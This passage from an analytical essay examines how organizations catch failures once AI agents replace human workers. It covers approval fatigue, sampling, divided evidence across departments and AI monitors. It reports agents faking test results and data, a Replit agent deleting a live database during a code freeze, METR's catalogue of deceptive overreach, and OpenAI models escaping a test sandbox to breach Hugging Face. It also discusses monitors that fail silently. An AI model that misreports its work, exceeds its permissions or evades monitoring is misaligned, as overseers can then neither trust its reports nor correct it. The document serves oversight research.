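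The easiest assumption to drop is that someone approves each decision individually, and Romanchuk and Bondar suggest dropping it. An organization could make someone responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system, or it could accept liability for the results and let the system decide. Otherwise it has to limit how much its agents produce. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a cap of this kind. When the load on each reviewer gets too high, the organization slows its approvals, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers.

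Meta no longer requires a person to approve every code change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts changes by risk. It excludes sensitive code, predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and has a language model read the change. Changes that pass can go live without human review, and the rest go to a person. For some mechanical edits, engineers approve the program that makes them instead of reviewing each edit.

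The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into the codebase. Meta reversed changes that went through the system a third as often as other changes, and they caused incidents one-fiftieth as often. But Meta had selected them because they looked safe, so the comparison doesn't show that the system catches as many mistakes as a person would. Still, the number of changes shows that a large company can take hundreds of thousands of decisions out of G. The risk is that the system will classify a dangerous change as safe and nobody will read it.

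Reviewers also prioritize informally. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 57% said they concentrated on selected parts of a change and 36% adjusted their attention to its risk. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that they didn't reject changes just because AI had written them. They were more willing to review a change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence that it worked, and had an identifiable person who would maintain it. These are sensible ways to ration attention, but a change can meet all three conditions and still be wrong.

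### Whether more automated checks make things worse

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding another automated test, the obvious response when something goes wrong, widens the gap between approving code and understanding it. A reviewer who is short of time will use the quickest evidence available, and checking for a green tick is much quicker than reading the code. Each new test gives her another tick but no more time to read. Eventually the team comes to expect reviews based on ticks, and reading the code becomes unusual.

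At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. But the volume of work tripled over the same period, so the share with human comments might have fallen even without automated reviews.

Even if the argument is right about understanding, the organization may not catch fewer failures. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all failures by reading. The company adds tests that catch 60%, and she relaxes and catches only 30%. If the tests and the reviewer miss failures independently, together they catch 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%, even though she understands less. But for failures the tests can't detect, such as code that works but does something nobody asked for, the company's catch rate falls from 50% to 30%.

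He and colleagues also found that the company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes after review became lighter. Perhaps the automated reviews made up for the lost human ones, or the human ones had never caught much. But the company reverses only the changes whose faults someone notices, so faults could also have risen unnoticed.

### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide some of the best data on how people approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or edits a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Unlike complacency, approval fatigue can develop even when the agent is unreliable, because a long enough series of prompts can tire anyone.

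Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were fine, so the figure alone is weak evidence that users approve without checking. Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, so they do push back when asked about the task as a whole. Many avoid the prompts altogether, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

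Tests with planted mistakes give better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They caught about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

This is a very low rate for commands meant to be obviously dangerous. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also using the study to argue for replacing the prompts with an automated check it had built.

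### Fewer approvals but more interruptions

Experienced users might approve fewer individual actions and still supervise better. Someone who has stopped clicking through harmless commands can watch what the agent is doing and interrupt it when it goes wrong. Blockchain News reported, from data Anthropic published in February 2026, that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarizes Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when they are needed.

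The interruptions do suggest that these users are still watching. The Decoder, however, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead. If experienced users set larger tasks and the agent takes twice as many actions per turn, interrupting 9% of turns means slightly fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic post copied by The Greek Courier, reports that interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs fewer interruptions, so this decline could be entirely healthy.

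These figures don't measure the share of the agent's mistakes that people caught. To test whether experienced users intervene better, researchers could plant mistakes in both groups' sessions. The planted mistakes would have to include silent failures, because users interrupt only if they see something wrong while the agent is still running.

### Whether reviewers become more lenient

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between each person's earliest and latest tenth of reviews. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

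Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, found that the rise remained after accounting for the date and the size of the change. But neither analysis measured code quality, and if the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more of their work with fewer comments.

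Other studies point the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% typical of human-written ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code, which might mean that they checked it more closely or that the code was worse.

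These findings can all be true, because a project might review more of its agents' changes while each reviewer looks less closely. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author checking her own work.

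### What sampling can find

An organization that can't check everything can check a random sample. If a share p of decisions are failures and someone checks n decisions, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This assumes the checker recognizes every failure she checks. If she recognizes only a share s of them, p becomes s × p. The table shows how many decisions she must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, and how long that takes at the 20 minutes per check used earlier.

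| Failure rate | Checks needed if she recognizes every failure | Hours of checking | Checks needed if she recognizes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 20 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 | 5,990 |

Sampling finds common failures quickly but rare ones slowly. A reviewer with eight hours a week would probably find a problem affecting 5% of decisions within three weeks, no matter how many thousands of decisions the agents were making. For a problem affecting 0.1%, she would need more than two years. If she were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and recognized only 13.6% of failures, she would need about 22,000 checks to find the rarer problem. However, someone who examines a few decisions carefully should do better than someone clicking through prompts.

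Finding one failure is much easier than finding them all. If ten of 10,000 payments are wrong, a reviewer who checks 2,995 at random will catch about three on average. That may be enough if it leads the organization to search for the other seven. If the reviewer finds no failures in 2,995 checks, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but it may not be zero.

Combining sampling with triage reduces the number of checks needed to find a failure. Suppose the overall failure rate is 0.1% and the riskiest tenth of decisions contains half the failures. The failure rate in that tenth is then 0.5%, and 598 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The organization still has to sample the decisions it scored as low-risk, because otherwise it will never learn if those scores are wrong. A 95% chance of finding a failure among those decisions requires about 5,400 checks.

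No sample is large enough if the checker can't see the evidence. Suppose a customer gets a refund for a television that never came back, and only the warehouse's records would show this. Someone who samples refund records has a recognition rate of zero for that failure, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding it for any n.

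## Failures that no single department can see

A customer might tell the retailer's support desk that she has sent back a $600 television. An agent reads her ticket, confirms that she bought the television less than 30 days ago, and refunds her card. The ticket is valid because she did contact support and fill in the return form, and the payment is valid because the agent sent the right amount to the right card, but the television never arrived at the warehouse.

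Only the warehouse's records could reveal the mistake, but its staff are unlikely to find it. Nothing happens in a warehouse when a television doesn't arrive, and most televisions the retailer sells never come back, so the staff have no reason to look for this one unless someone tells them about the refund.

### Why each department's clue looks too weak

Even a missing arrival record doesn't prove that the refund was a mistake. The television might still be on a lorry, or a worker might have put it on a shelf without scanning it. Departments often have clues like this, which are some evidence of a mistake but not enough to justify an investigation.

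Suppose 1% of the retailer's refunds are bad, meaning the item never came back, and four departments can each see one warning sign. Support staff see that the customer gave no tracking number, and finance staff see that she has recently claimed other refunds. Delivery staff see that no driver logged a pick-up, and warehouse staff see that their stock count is short. Each sign appears with 60% of bad refunds and 20% of good ones, so it is three times as common with bad refunds, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3.

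A 1% probability that a refund is bad equals odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, each independent clue multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which here is 3. One clue raises the probability to about 3%, two to 8%, three to 21%, and all four to 45%, or odds of 81 to 99.

If the retailer investigates only refunds with more than a 20% chance of being bad, no department would investigate based on its own clue alone. This is sensible, because each department would have to check 34 refunds to find a bad one. The table shows what happens with 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are bad.

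| Rule | Refunds to check | Bad refunds found | Checks for each one found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One department checks every refund with its own clue | 2,040 | 60 | 34 |
| Check refunds with at least two of the four clues | 1,872 | 82 | 23 |
| Check refunds with at least three | 317 | 48 | 7 |
| Check refunds with all four | 29 | 13 | 2 |

If the retailer pools its departments' clues and checks refunds that have at least two, it finds more bad refunds than any one department could, with less work. Checking only refunds that have all four clues is very efficient but misses 87 of the 100 bad refunds.

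These figures assume that, among bad refunds and among good ones, seeing one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. But a good refund may lack both a tracking number and a logged pick-up because the customer left her parcel at a shop. If those two clues always appeared together, they would count as one, and all four clues would raise the probability to 21% rather than 45%.

Clues can also be stronger together than the multiplication suggests. A refund by itself is hardly evidence of a problem, and neither is a customer keeping the television they bought. But if a customer was refunded for a television and still has it, something has very probably gone wrong.

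### Disasters that built up unnoticed

Sociologists studied divided evidence long before AI agents existed. Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared public inquiries into three major disasters to find out how large organizations miss what is happening. The cases shared several features, including rigid beliefs within the organization, problems that distracted from the real one, difficulty handling information, and neglect of outsiders' complaints. Turner later called the slow build-up to a disaster "incubation". Because he started from disasters, his cases can't show how many organizations have the same weaknesses and never suffer one.

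The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing seven astronauts. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Diane Vaughan concluded from an archive of more than 200,000 documents that NASA managers had followed the rules and made a mistake. The accepted explanation had been that they knowingly broke safety rules under pressure to keep to the launch schedule.

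The shuttle's booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier flights. Each time, engineers found a local cause and fixed it, and the boosters usually came back undamaged from the next flights until another problem appeared. After the disaster, the damage looked like a clear series of warnings, but the engineers had received the signals one at a time and judged them weak, mixed or routine. They gradually accepted more damage as normal.

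One of the three causes Vaughan identified was structural secrecy. According to Psych Safety's summary, the division of labour, segmented information and silos at NASA prevented people from putting the whole picture together. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The retailer has structural secrecy too, even if all its staff would happily answer any question about their own records.

Divided information explains only part of what happened at NASA. The people with the evidence did talk to each other: engineers warned against launching in the cold, and managers argued with them the night before about what the evidence meant. When NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, the detection chain failed only at its last step. Cameras had recorded a piece of foam hitting the shuttle during launch, and according to Vaughan's *NASA Revisited*, worried engineers asked for satellite images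 of the damage but managers turned them down.

### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took 11 years to recognize a fatal defect in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. The ignition switch turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee could cut the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), GM admitted that the switches had caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths.

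GM's engineers knew that the cars stalled, but they treated this as a customer satisfaction problem because they thought drivers could still steer to the side of the road. From 2007, GM staff also knew that airbags in some Cobalts weren't inflating in crashes. The company hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why nobody had connected the two problems. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told the US Senate that the engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 hadn't understood that turning the key to "accessory" switched the airbags off. Staff who later looked into the airbags didn't use information in GM's own databases.

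Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, connected the ignition switch to the airbag failure while investigating a 2006 Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers. He found the ignition in the accessory position and saw that the airbags hadn't inflated. He then found five complaints to regulators about Cobalts stalling, three of them from drivers whose legs had touched the ignition or key chain, and a bulletin in which GM had told its dealers about the switch. A stalled car or a failed airbag could have had many causes, but Young had all of this evidence together. GM had a copy of his report in its files in 2007, but no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

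GM even had a committee meant to prevent this kind of mistake. Its members came from across the company's engineering groups so that they could recognize when a problem in one part of a car affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). But GM's committees thought they were dealing with an annoyance, so they debated whether a fix was worth the money.

Comparing more records might not have helped, because in 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old part number. Investigators later couldn't understand why the accident figures changed so sharply with the 2008 model year when the cars apparently had the same switch. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer found the explanation by taking the switches apart and comparing them. GM then took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

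Some critics doubt that divided knowledge was the main problem. In its *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014), the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, accused Valukas of leaving out material showing that GM's highest levels of management considered stalling a safety defect. If that is right, the failure was less about noticing the defect than about acting on it. In a speech reproduced in Pro Rhetoric's *A Fundamental Failure*, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that the report described a company that "operated in silos". GM had a reason to prefer that explanation, because it made the company look incompetent rather than dishonest. Valukas also wasn't a complete outsider. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that he chaired a law firm that GM already used.

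People missed all this without AI. An agent searching GM's files for unexplained airbag failures might have found Young's report in 2007, because software can read an entire archive, which no engineer has time to do, though the reused part number could still have misled it.

### The colleagues who carry news

Before the retailer had agents, a support clerk who was unsure about a return could phone the warehouse. A worker there might say that the television hadn't arrived, and that it was the third one that week. The clerk would learn that this refund was probably bad and that there might be a wider problem. Nobody designed this call as a safety check, so the retailer probably won't list it among the tasks the agent has to take over.

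Staff also pass information between departments when they change jobs, cover for each other or have lunch together. A clerk who used to work in the warehouse knows that returned televisions often arrive without a label. If the retailer automates both departments, it loses this exchange of information along with the staff.

Software hasn't replaced such people in detecting fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's 2026 collection, while automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed only 3%. Some of this gap probably arises because ACFE asks fraud examiners about frauds they investigated, and a payment that software blocks on the first day may never reach an examiner.

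Tips are a common way to discover fraud, but a slow one. Frauds discovered through a tip had typically run for 12 months, compared with seven months for those caught by automated monitoring. The gap may exist only because monitoring catches the kinds of fraud that are easier to see in transaction data, but it is still a good reason not to assume that people are always better at detecting fraud. The delay matters because a typical fraud cost its victim $9,400 for each month it ran.

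Employees' tips expose about a quarter of frauds, so replacing half of the employees who send those tips could remove the person who would have first reported about 12% of frauds. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that nobody else would notice the fraud. Many would presumably come out later through an audit or a customer. An organization with fewer employees also has fewer people who could steal from it.

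Who receives the news also matters. When whistleblowers told someone directly rather than through a hotline or other formal channel, they most often went first to their own supervisor (32%). In an automated department, a warehouse worker may not know who supervises the refund agent, or whether anyone does. A formal channel such as a hotline could help. Frauds typically lasted 11 months in organizations with hotlines and 17 months in those without, although organizations with hotlines probably have better controls overall.

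Colleagues can also notice odd behaviour in someone committing fraud, even if they never see the transactions. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. An agent that keeps paying false refunds shows no comparable sign, so the people around it have to notice the refunds.

### Separate permissions and separate memories

The retailer might give its refund agent access to support tickets and payments but not to the warehouse database. This is sensible security, because a customer who tricks the agent can't use it to tamper with the stock records. The support clerk may have had the same restriction, but she could phone someone who had access. An agent that isn't allowed to read a record, and hasn't been told to ask anyone about it, does the task without that record.

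An agent can also have the permissions of a colleague. The 2026 paper *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes Team Agent, an experimental agent that its developers placed in real teams to help with background coordination. People could adjust its file access as they would a human teammate's. Such an agent could pass on some of the news that staff used to carry, at least when that news is in files people choose to share with it.

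The refund failure is easy to fix. If the retailer gives the agent access to the warehouse's arrival records and makes it wait for a matching record before paying, the agent can check all 10,000 refunds, which the clerks never had time to do. The retailer would then be better at noticing this failure than it was before. But the retailer has to know in advance which records to compare, and the clerk's phone call also revealed things that nobody had thought to ask about.

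Memory can be just as divided. A clerk who has handled three claims from the same customer may remember her when the fourth arrives, but an agent that starts every ticket with no memory of earlier ones treats the fourth claim like the first. Giving each agent its own memory helps only if the customer keeps reaching the same agent, so the retailer would have to let its agents share what they store.

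When agents share information, they can also copy a mistake from one system to another. Suppose a customer says they returned an item, and the support agent writes "item returned" in the order record. A finance agent reads this and marks the return as confirmed, and a third agent counts it in the weekly report. An auditor then finds three records that agree, but all of them come from the customer's message.

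If she treats them as three independent confirmations, each making a bad refund three times less likely, she would put its probability at 0.04%. But they amount to one confirmation, which justifies an estimate of 0.34%, so she would underestimate the risk by a factor of nine. Clerks copy each other's mistakes too, but each additional clerk who handles the order might ask where the television is.

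The auditor can at least trace the records back to the message, because the retailer controls all three agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "singular governance" and distinguishes it from two harder situations, one where agents from several organizations work together under agreed rules and one where they meet on the open internet with no central authority. If a courier's agent tells the retailer's agent that a driver collected the television, the retailer may be unable to inspect the courier's records. Failures can then arise from agent interactions that no single organization's controls cover.

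### Patterns spread across many agents

Some failures look normal to every agent's supervisor and show up only when someone adds up the figures. Suppose the retailer runs 50 refund agents, each of which normally handles 20 claims a month from customers who have no tracking number. A group of fraudsters then makes 200 false claims of this kind, four to each agent.

| What the supervisor can see | Normal claims | Claims with the fraud | Normal random variation (one standard deviation) | Increase in standard deviations |
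|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent | 20 | 24 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 agents | 100 | 120 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 50 agents | 1,000 | 1,200 | 32 | 6.3 |

Someone who supervises one agent would see 24 claims instead of 20, which could easily be chance. Someone who supervises five might become suspicious. For someone who sees all 50, the increase is far too large to be chance, provided that claims normally arrive independently of each other. (They often don't. After Christmas, for example, the claims might rise for every agent at once.)

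The same fraud could slip past 50 clerks, since each sees only four extra claims. Clerks might mention the extra claims to each other, but an exact count is much easier to get with agents, because one database can record all their actions. The retailer therefore has a good chance of noticing this pattern with agents if it makes someone responsible for monitoring the total. If it divides the agents among ten supervisors and doesn't compare their results, each supervisor again sees only part of the pattern.

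Comparing workers' decisions is less likely to reveal a mistake that they all make. Suppose one clerk thinks "I've posted it" means that the television has arrived. Her refunds will look different from everyone else's, and a colleague may correct her. But if all 50 agents run on the same model with the same instructions, they may all misread the message in the same way. If the supervisor compared their refunds, she would find that they agree. To find the mistake, she would need evidence from outside the group, such as the warehouse's record of arrivals.

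### What the Procter & Gamble experiment shows

AI can also bring departments closer together. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They had 791 professionals spend a day developing ideas for real business problems, and randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development (R&D) and one from the commercial side.

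Among people who worked alone without AI, those from R&D proposed more technical ideas and those from the commercial side proposed more commercial ones. With AI, this difference disappeared. Individuals with AI also scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on quality than individuals without it. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 higher than those individuals, so one person with a chatbot did about as well as two people from different departments.

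A chatbot might help the retailer's support clerk in the same way. It could explain how warehouses usually record returns, and she might then think to check for a scan. But it couldn't tell her whether this television had arrived unless it had access to the warehouse's records. The experiment shows that AI can supply some of another department's general knowledge, but the refund failed because of a specific fact that only the warehouse had.

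The experiment also didn't test whether people noticed failures. Its closest measure was whether each person or pair, after coming up with five ideas, chose the best one to develop. Pairs without AI did so about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and 20% for choosing at random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to affirm people's ideas, while a human colleague may disagree.

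This is slight evidence that AI could make people worse at judging work, because the participants may not have used the AI to choose, and picking the best of five ideas is a different skill from spotting a false refund. The ideas chosen by people with AI were also better on average than those chosen by people without it, because their ideas were better to begin with.

For the quality of new product ideas, these results support replacing some pairs with one person and a chatbot. But most of the pairs hadn't worked together before, and they met for a single day by video. The experiment therefore couldn't measure what a colleague from another department contributes over months by mentioning problems she has heard about in her own. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) raises the related open question of whether people can still evaluate work together when each of them does it in a private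 session with an AI. If the support clerk asks her chatbot about the missing television instead of phoning the warehouse, the warehouse worker doesn't hear her question and can't tell her about the other two.

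## Relying on agents and AI monitors to report failures

If the support clerk no longer phones the warehouse, her manager usually has to learn about bad refunds from the agents' task summaries and ticket statuses, and from a dashboard that counts the statuses. Managers have always relied on reports from whoever did the work, but a manager who doubts one clerk's report can ask another clerk. In a department run by agents, all the reports may come from agents.

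### How "tests: pass" reaches a manager

Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to change its refund software so that it waits for a warehouse scan before paying. The agent writes the code and tries to run the tests, but the password for the test database has expired, so no tests run. The agent still ends its summary with "tests: pass". It may have inferred from the code that the tests would pass, or it may just have filled in the usual format.

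| Place | Text | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's summary | "Tests: pass" | None, because no tests ran |
| Ticket | "Done, tested" | The agent's summary |
| Weekly report by a second agent | "All 200 changes passed their tests" | The tickets |
| Dashboard | 100%, in green | The weekly report |
| Manager's report to the board | "We test everything we release" | The dashboard |

Only the first entry misstates what it is based on. The second agent counted the tickets correctly, and the manager read the dashboard correctly. Someone who opened the agent's summary might have noticed the missing test output, but the dashboard has no space for test output, so nobody looking at the dashboard would notice that it was missing.

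Human developers also write "tested" on tickets without having tested anything. Many software teams prevent this by having a separate program run the tests and record the results. If only that program can set the status, an agent can falsely claim in its summary that it tested the code, but it can't mark the ticket as tested. The recorded result is still a proxy signal, because faulty code can pass its tests, but it does show that the tests ran.

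Most office work has no equivalent of that program. If an agent writes "checked the contract, no notice period", the manager can't repeat the check automatically. She has to read the contract herself or trust the agent.

Trusting an agent's report that tests passed will usually turn out fine. If 2% of these reports are false, a manager who checks one at random will find it correct 98% of the time and will probably soon stop checking. With 200 changes a week, about four go untested each week while the dashboard shows a 100% pass rate.

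### The Replit database deletion

A well-known case of false reports comes from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. TechTarget reports that on 17 July 2025 Jason Lemkin, chief executive of the software business SaaStr, posted that the agent he was using had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data, fake reports and a false account of a unit test. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, it had also generated 4,000 fictional users. The agent also deleted the live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything.

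In California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Lemkin recalls that he caught the problem himself, rather than through the agent's reports, when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. The agent then told him that he couldn't recover the data by rolling back the database. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it by hand and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or hadn't known what the options were.

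The batch job was useful because its failure didn't depend on anything the agent wrote. If the job had run normally on the invented data, Lemkin might have kept believing the reports for much longer.

Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. He said the agent lied to him and eventually admitted lying on purpose. The admission is weak evidence of a motive, because the agent wrote it in reply to an angry user demanding an explanation. The case is also more than a year old, and agents have improved a great deal since. On the other hand, Lemkin said he spent 80 hours that week working with the agent, so he was watching it far more closely than someone who supervises 50 agents could.

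Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent only plans. These are sensible ways to limit the damage an agent can do, but they wouldn't stop it from reporting that tests had passed when they hadn't.

### METR's collection of incidents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has collected more recent cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). It found both in 25 cases. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

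METR also found that no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases "if applied". This suggests that deployers could use existing tools to catch many failures they would otherwise miss.

But the finding that monitoring could catch every known incident is partly a selection effect, because a case could only enter the collection if someone had caught it. If an agent had successfully erased its traces, METR would probably never have heard of it. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

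The 44 cases also can't show how often agents misbehave. METR began the collection for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It took 18 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting from a quick review in which it found more than 100 solutions involving cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's behaviour, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Participating companies shared the other two anonymously. Anthropic supplied nearly half the cases, perhaps only because it publishes more about its models' misbehaviour than other companies do.

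The collection covers only deliberate actions, so it leaves out cases where an agent misreads an error message and mistakenly reports success. Both kinds of false report mislead a manager who reads "tests: pass".

A deployer can measure its own rate of false reports more easily than anyone can estimate a general one. Suppose the retailer picks 300 "tests: pass" claims at random, reruns the tests and finds that six were false. Its best estimate is that 2% of such claims are false, and the true figure is probably between 1% and 4%. Measuring the rate for claims about contracts would take much more work, because someone would have to read the contracts.

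### What staff think they can catch

Few organizations seem to have taken such measurements. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives further results from the survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff in which most said AI helped them detect problems faster. Of those surveyed, 62% said they frequently used agents to work out why their systems had broken, and 56% had no way to measure the quality of the agents' output. If an agent blames the wrong component for an outage, an organization that can't measure output quality may repair something that wasn't broken and learn of the mistake only when the outage recurs.

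The survey also found that 85% of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, while 58% said they could reliably catch this. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built for AI, and 38% said their organization hadn't decided which team was responsible for a misbehaving agent.

Splunk, the Cisco company that ran the survey, sells monitoring tools, so it benefits if readers conclude that their current tools are inadequate. The comparison between 85% and 58% encourages that conclusion, because almost anyone will agree that seeing invented answers is important. However, the 58% could just as well be too high, because people don't know about the invented answers they believed. Planting invented answers in the agents' output and counting how many the staff caught would give a much better figure.

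### The case for AI monitors

Agents' reports may be unreliable, but agents can leave much better evidence of what they did than people do. Software can save every command an agent runs, every file it opens and every reply it receives. It can often also save the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. When a clerk approves a refund, the retailer has the approval and perhaps a short note, but no record of which documents she opened or why she didn't open the others.

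An AI monitor can compare this record with the agent's report. In the retailer's case, it would find "tests: pass" in the summary and a database error in the log where the test results should be. It could do this for all 200 changes every week, while managers have never been able to check every claim their staff made against a complete record of the work.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use monitors to track AI systems during training, testing and deployment. Even a mediocre monitor can improve on some human supervision. In Anthropic's coding study, professional testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted in their permission prompts.

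Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much a monitor can read. Anthropic had found four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To check for more, it searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

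At ten minutes each, one person would need about 770 working years to read all 9.2 million transcripts. Without AI, Anthropic could have checked only a small sample, which would almost certainly have missed the four incidents.

Monitors can also detect failures quickly. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, describes an OpenAI case in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that, so most of the delay came after detection. By comparison, the typical fraud in ACFE's collection ran for a year before anyone detected it. Fraudsters try much harder to hide than this agent apparently did, but an organization that learns of a failure the same day has a much better chance of limiting the damage.

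### OpenAI's retrospective test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later tested whether its chain-of-thought monitors would have flagged the activity. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

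If that's right, OpenAI's blindness was incidental, in Bajaj's terms, because the evidence was there and software could recognize it.

The test is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's recall (the share of bad behaviour it catches) for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this one. The monitor may well have become better at catching other kinds too, but the test doesn't show that. A better test would leave the monitor unchanged and try it on incidents that people discover later. It would also count false alarms, because a monitor that raises alerts constantly would have alerted the team before the breach even if it couldn't distinguish bad behaviour from normal activity.

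OpenAI also hadn't run the monitors on these tests of hacking ability, where trouble was perhaps most likely, although it had used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

Paging the security team might not have been enough either. A different security tool had raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

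### Monitors that aren't running

A monitor that someone forgot to switch on produces no alerts, just like one that has found nothing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon weren't running on its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of affected chats at 133 million, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this as an eleven-month gap that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier.

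A monitor that reports on agents' work can fail silently in the same way as these filters, which block dangerous answers. Bainbridge's question about who notices when an alarm stops working therefore applies to AI monitors. One answer is to send the monitor a known bad case every day and check that it raises an alert.

A monitor's coverage can matter more than its accuracy. If a monitor reads 60% of a company's agent runs and catches 80% of the failures in them, it catches 48% of all failures, assuming failures are equally common in the runs it doesn't read. Improving the monitor so that it catches 95% of the failures in those runs raises the total to 57%, while extending the original monitor to 95% of runs raises it to 76%.

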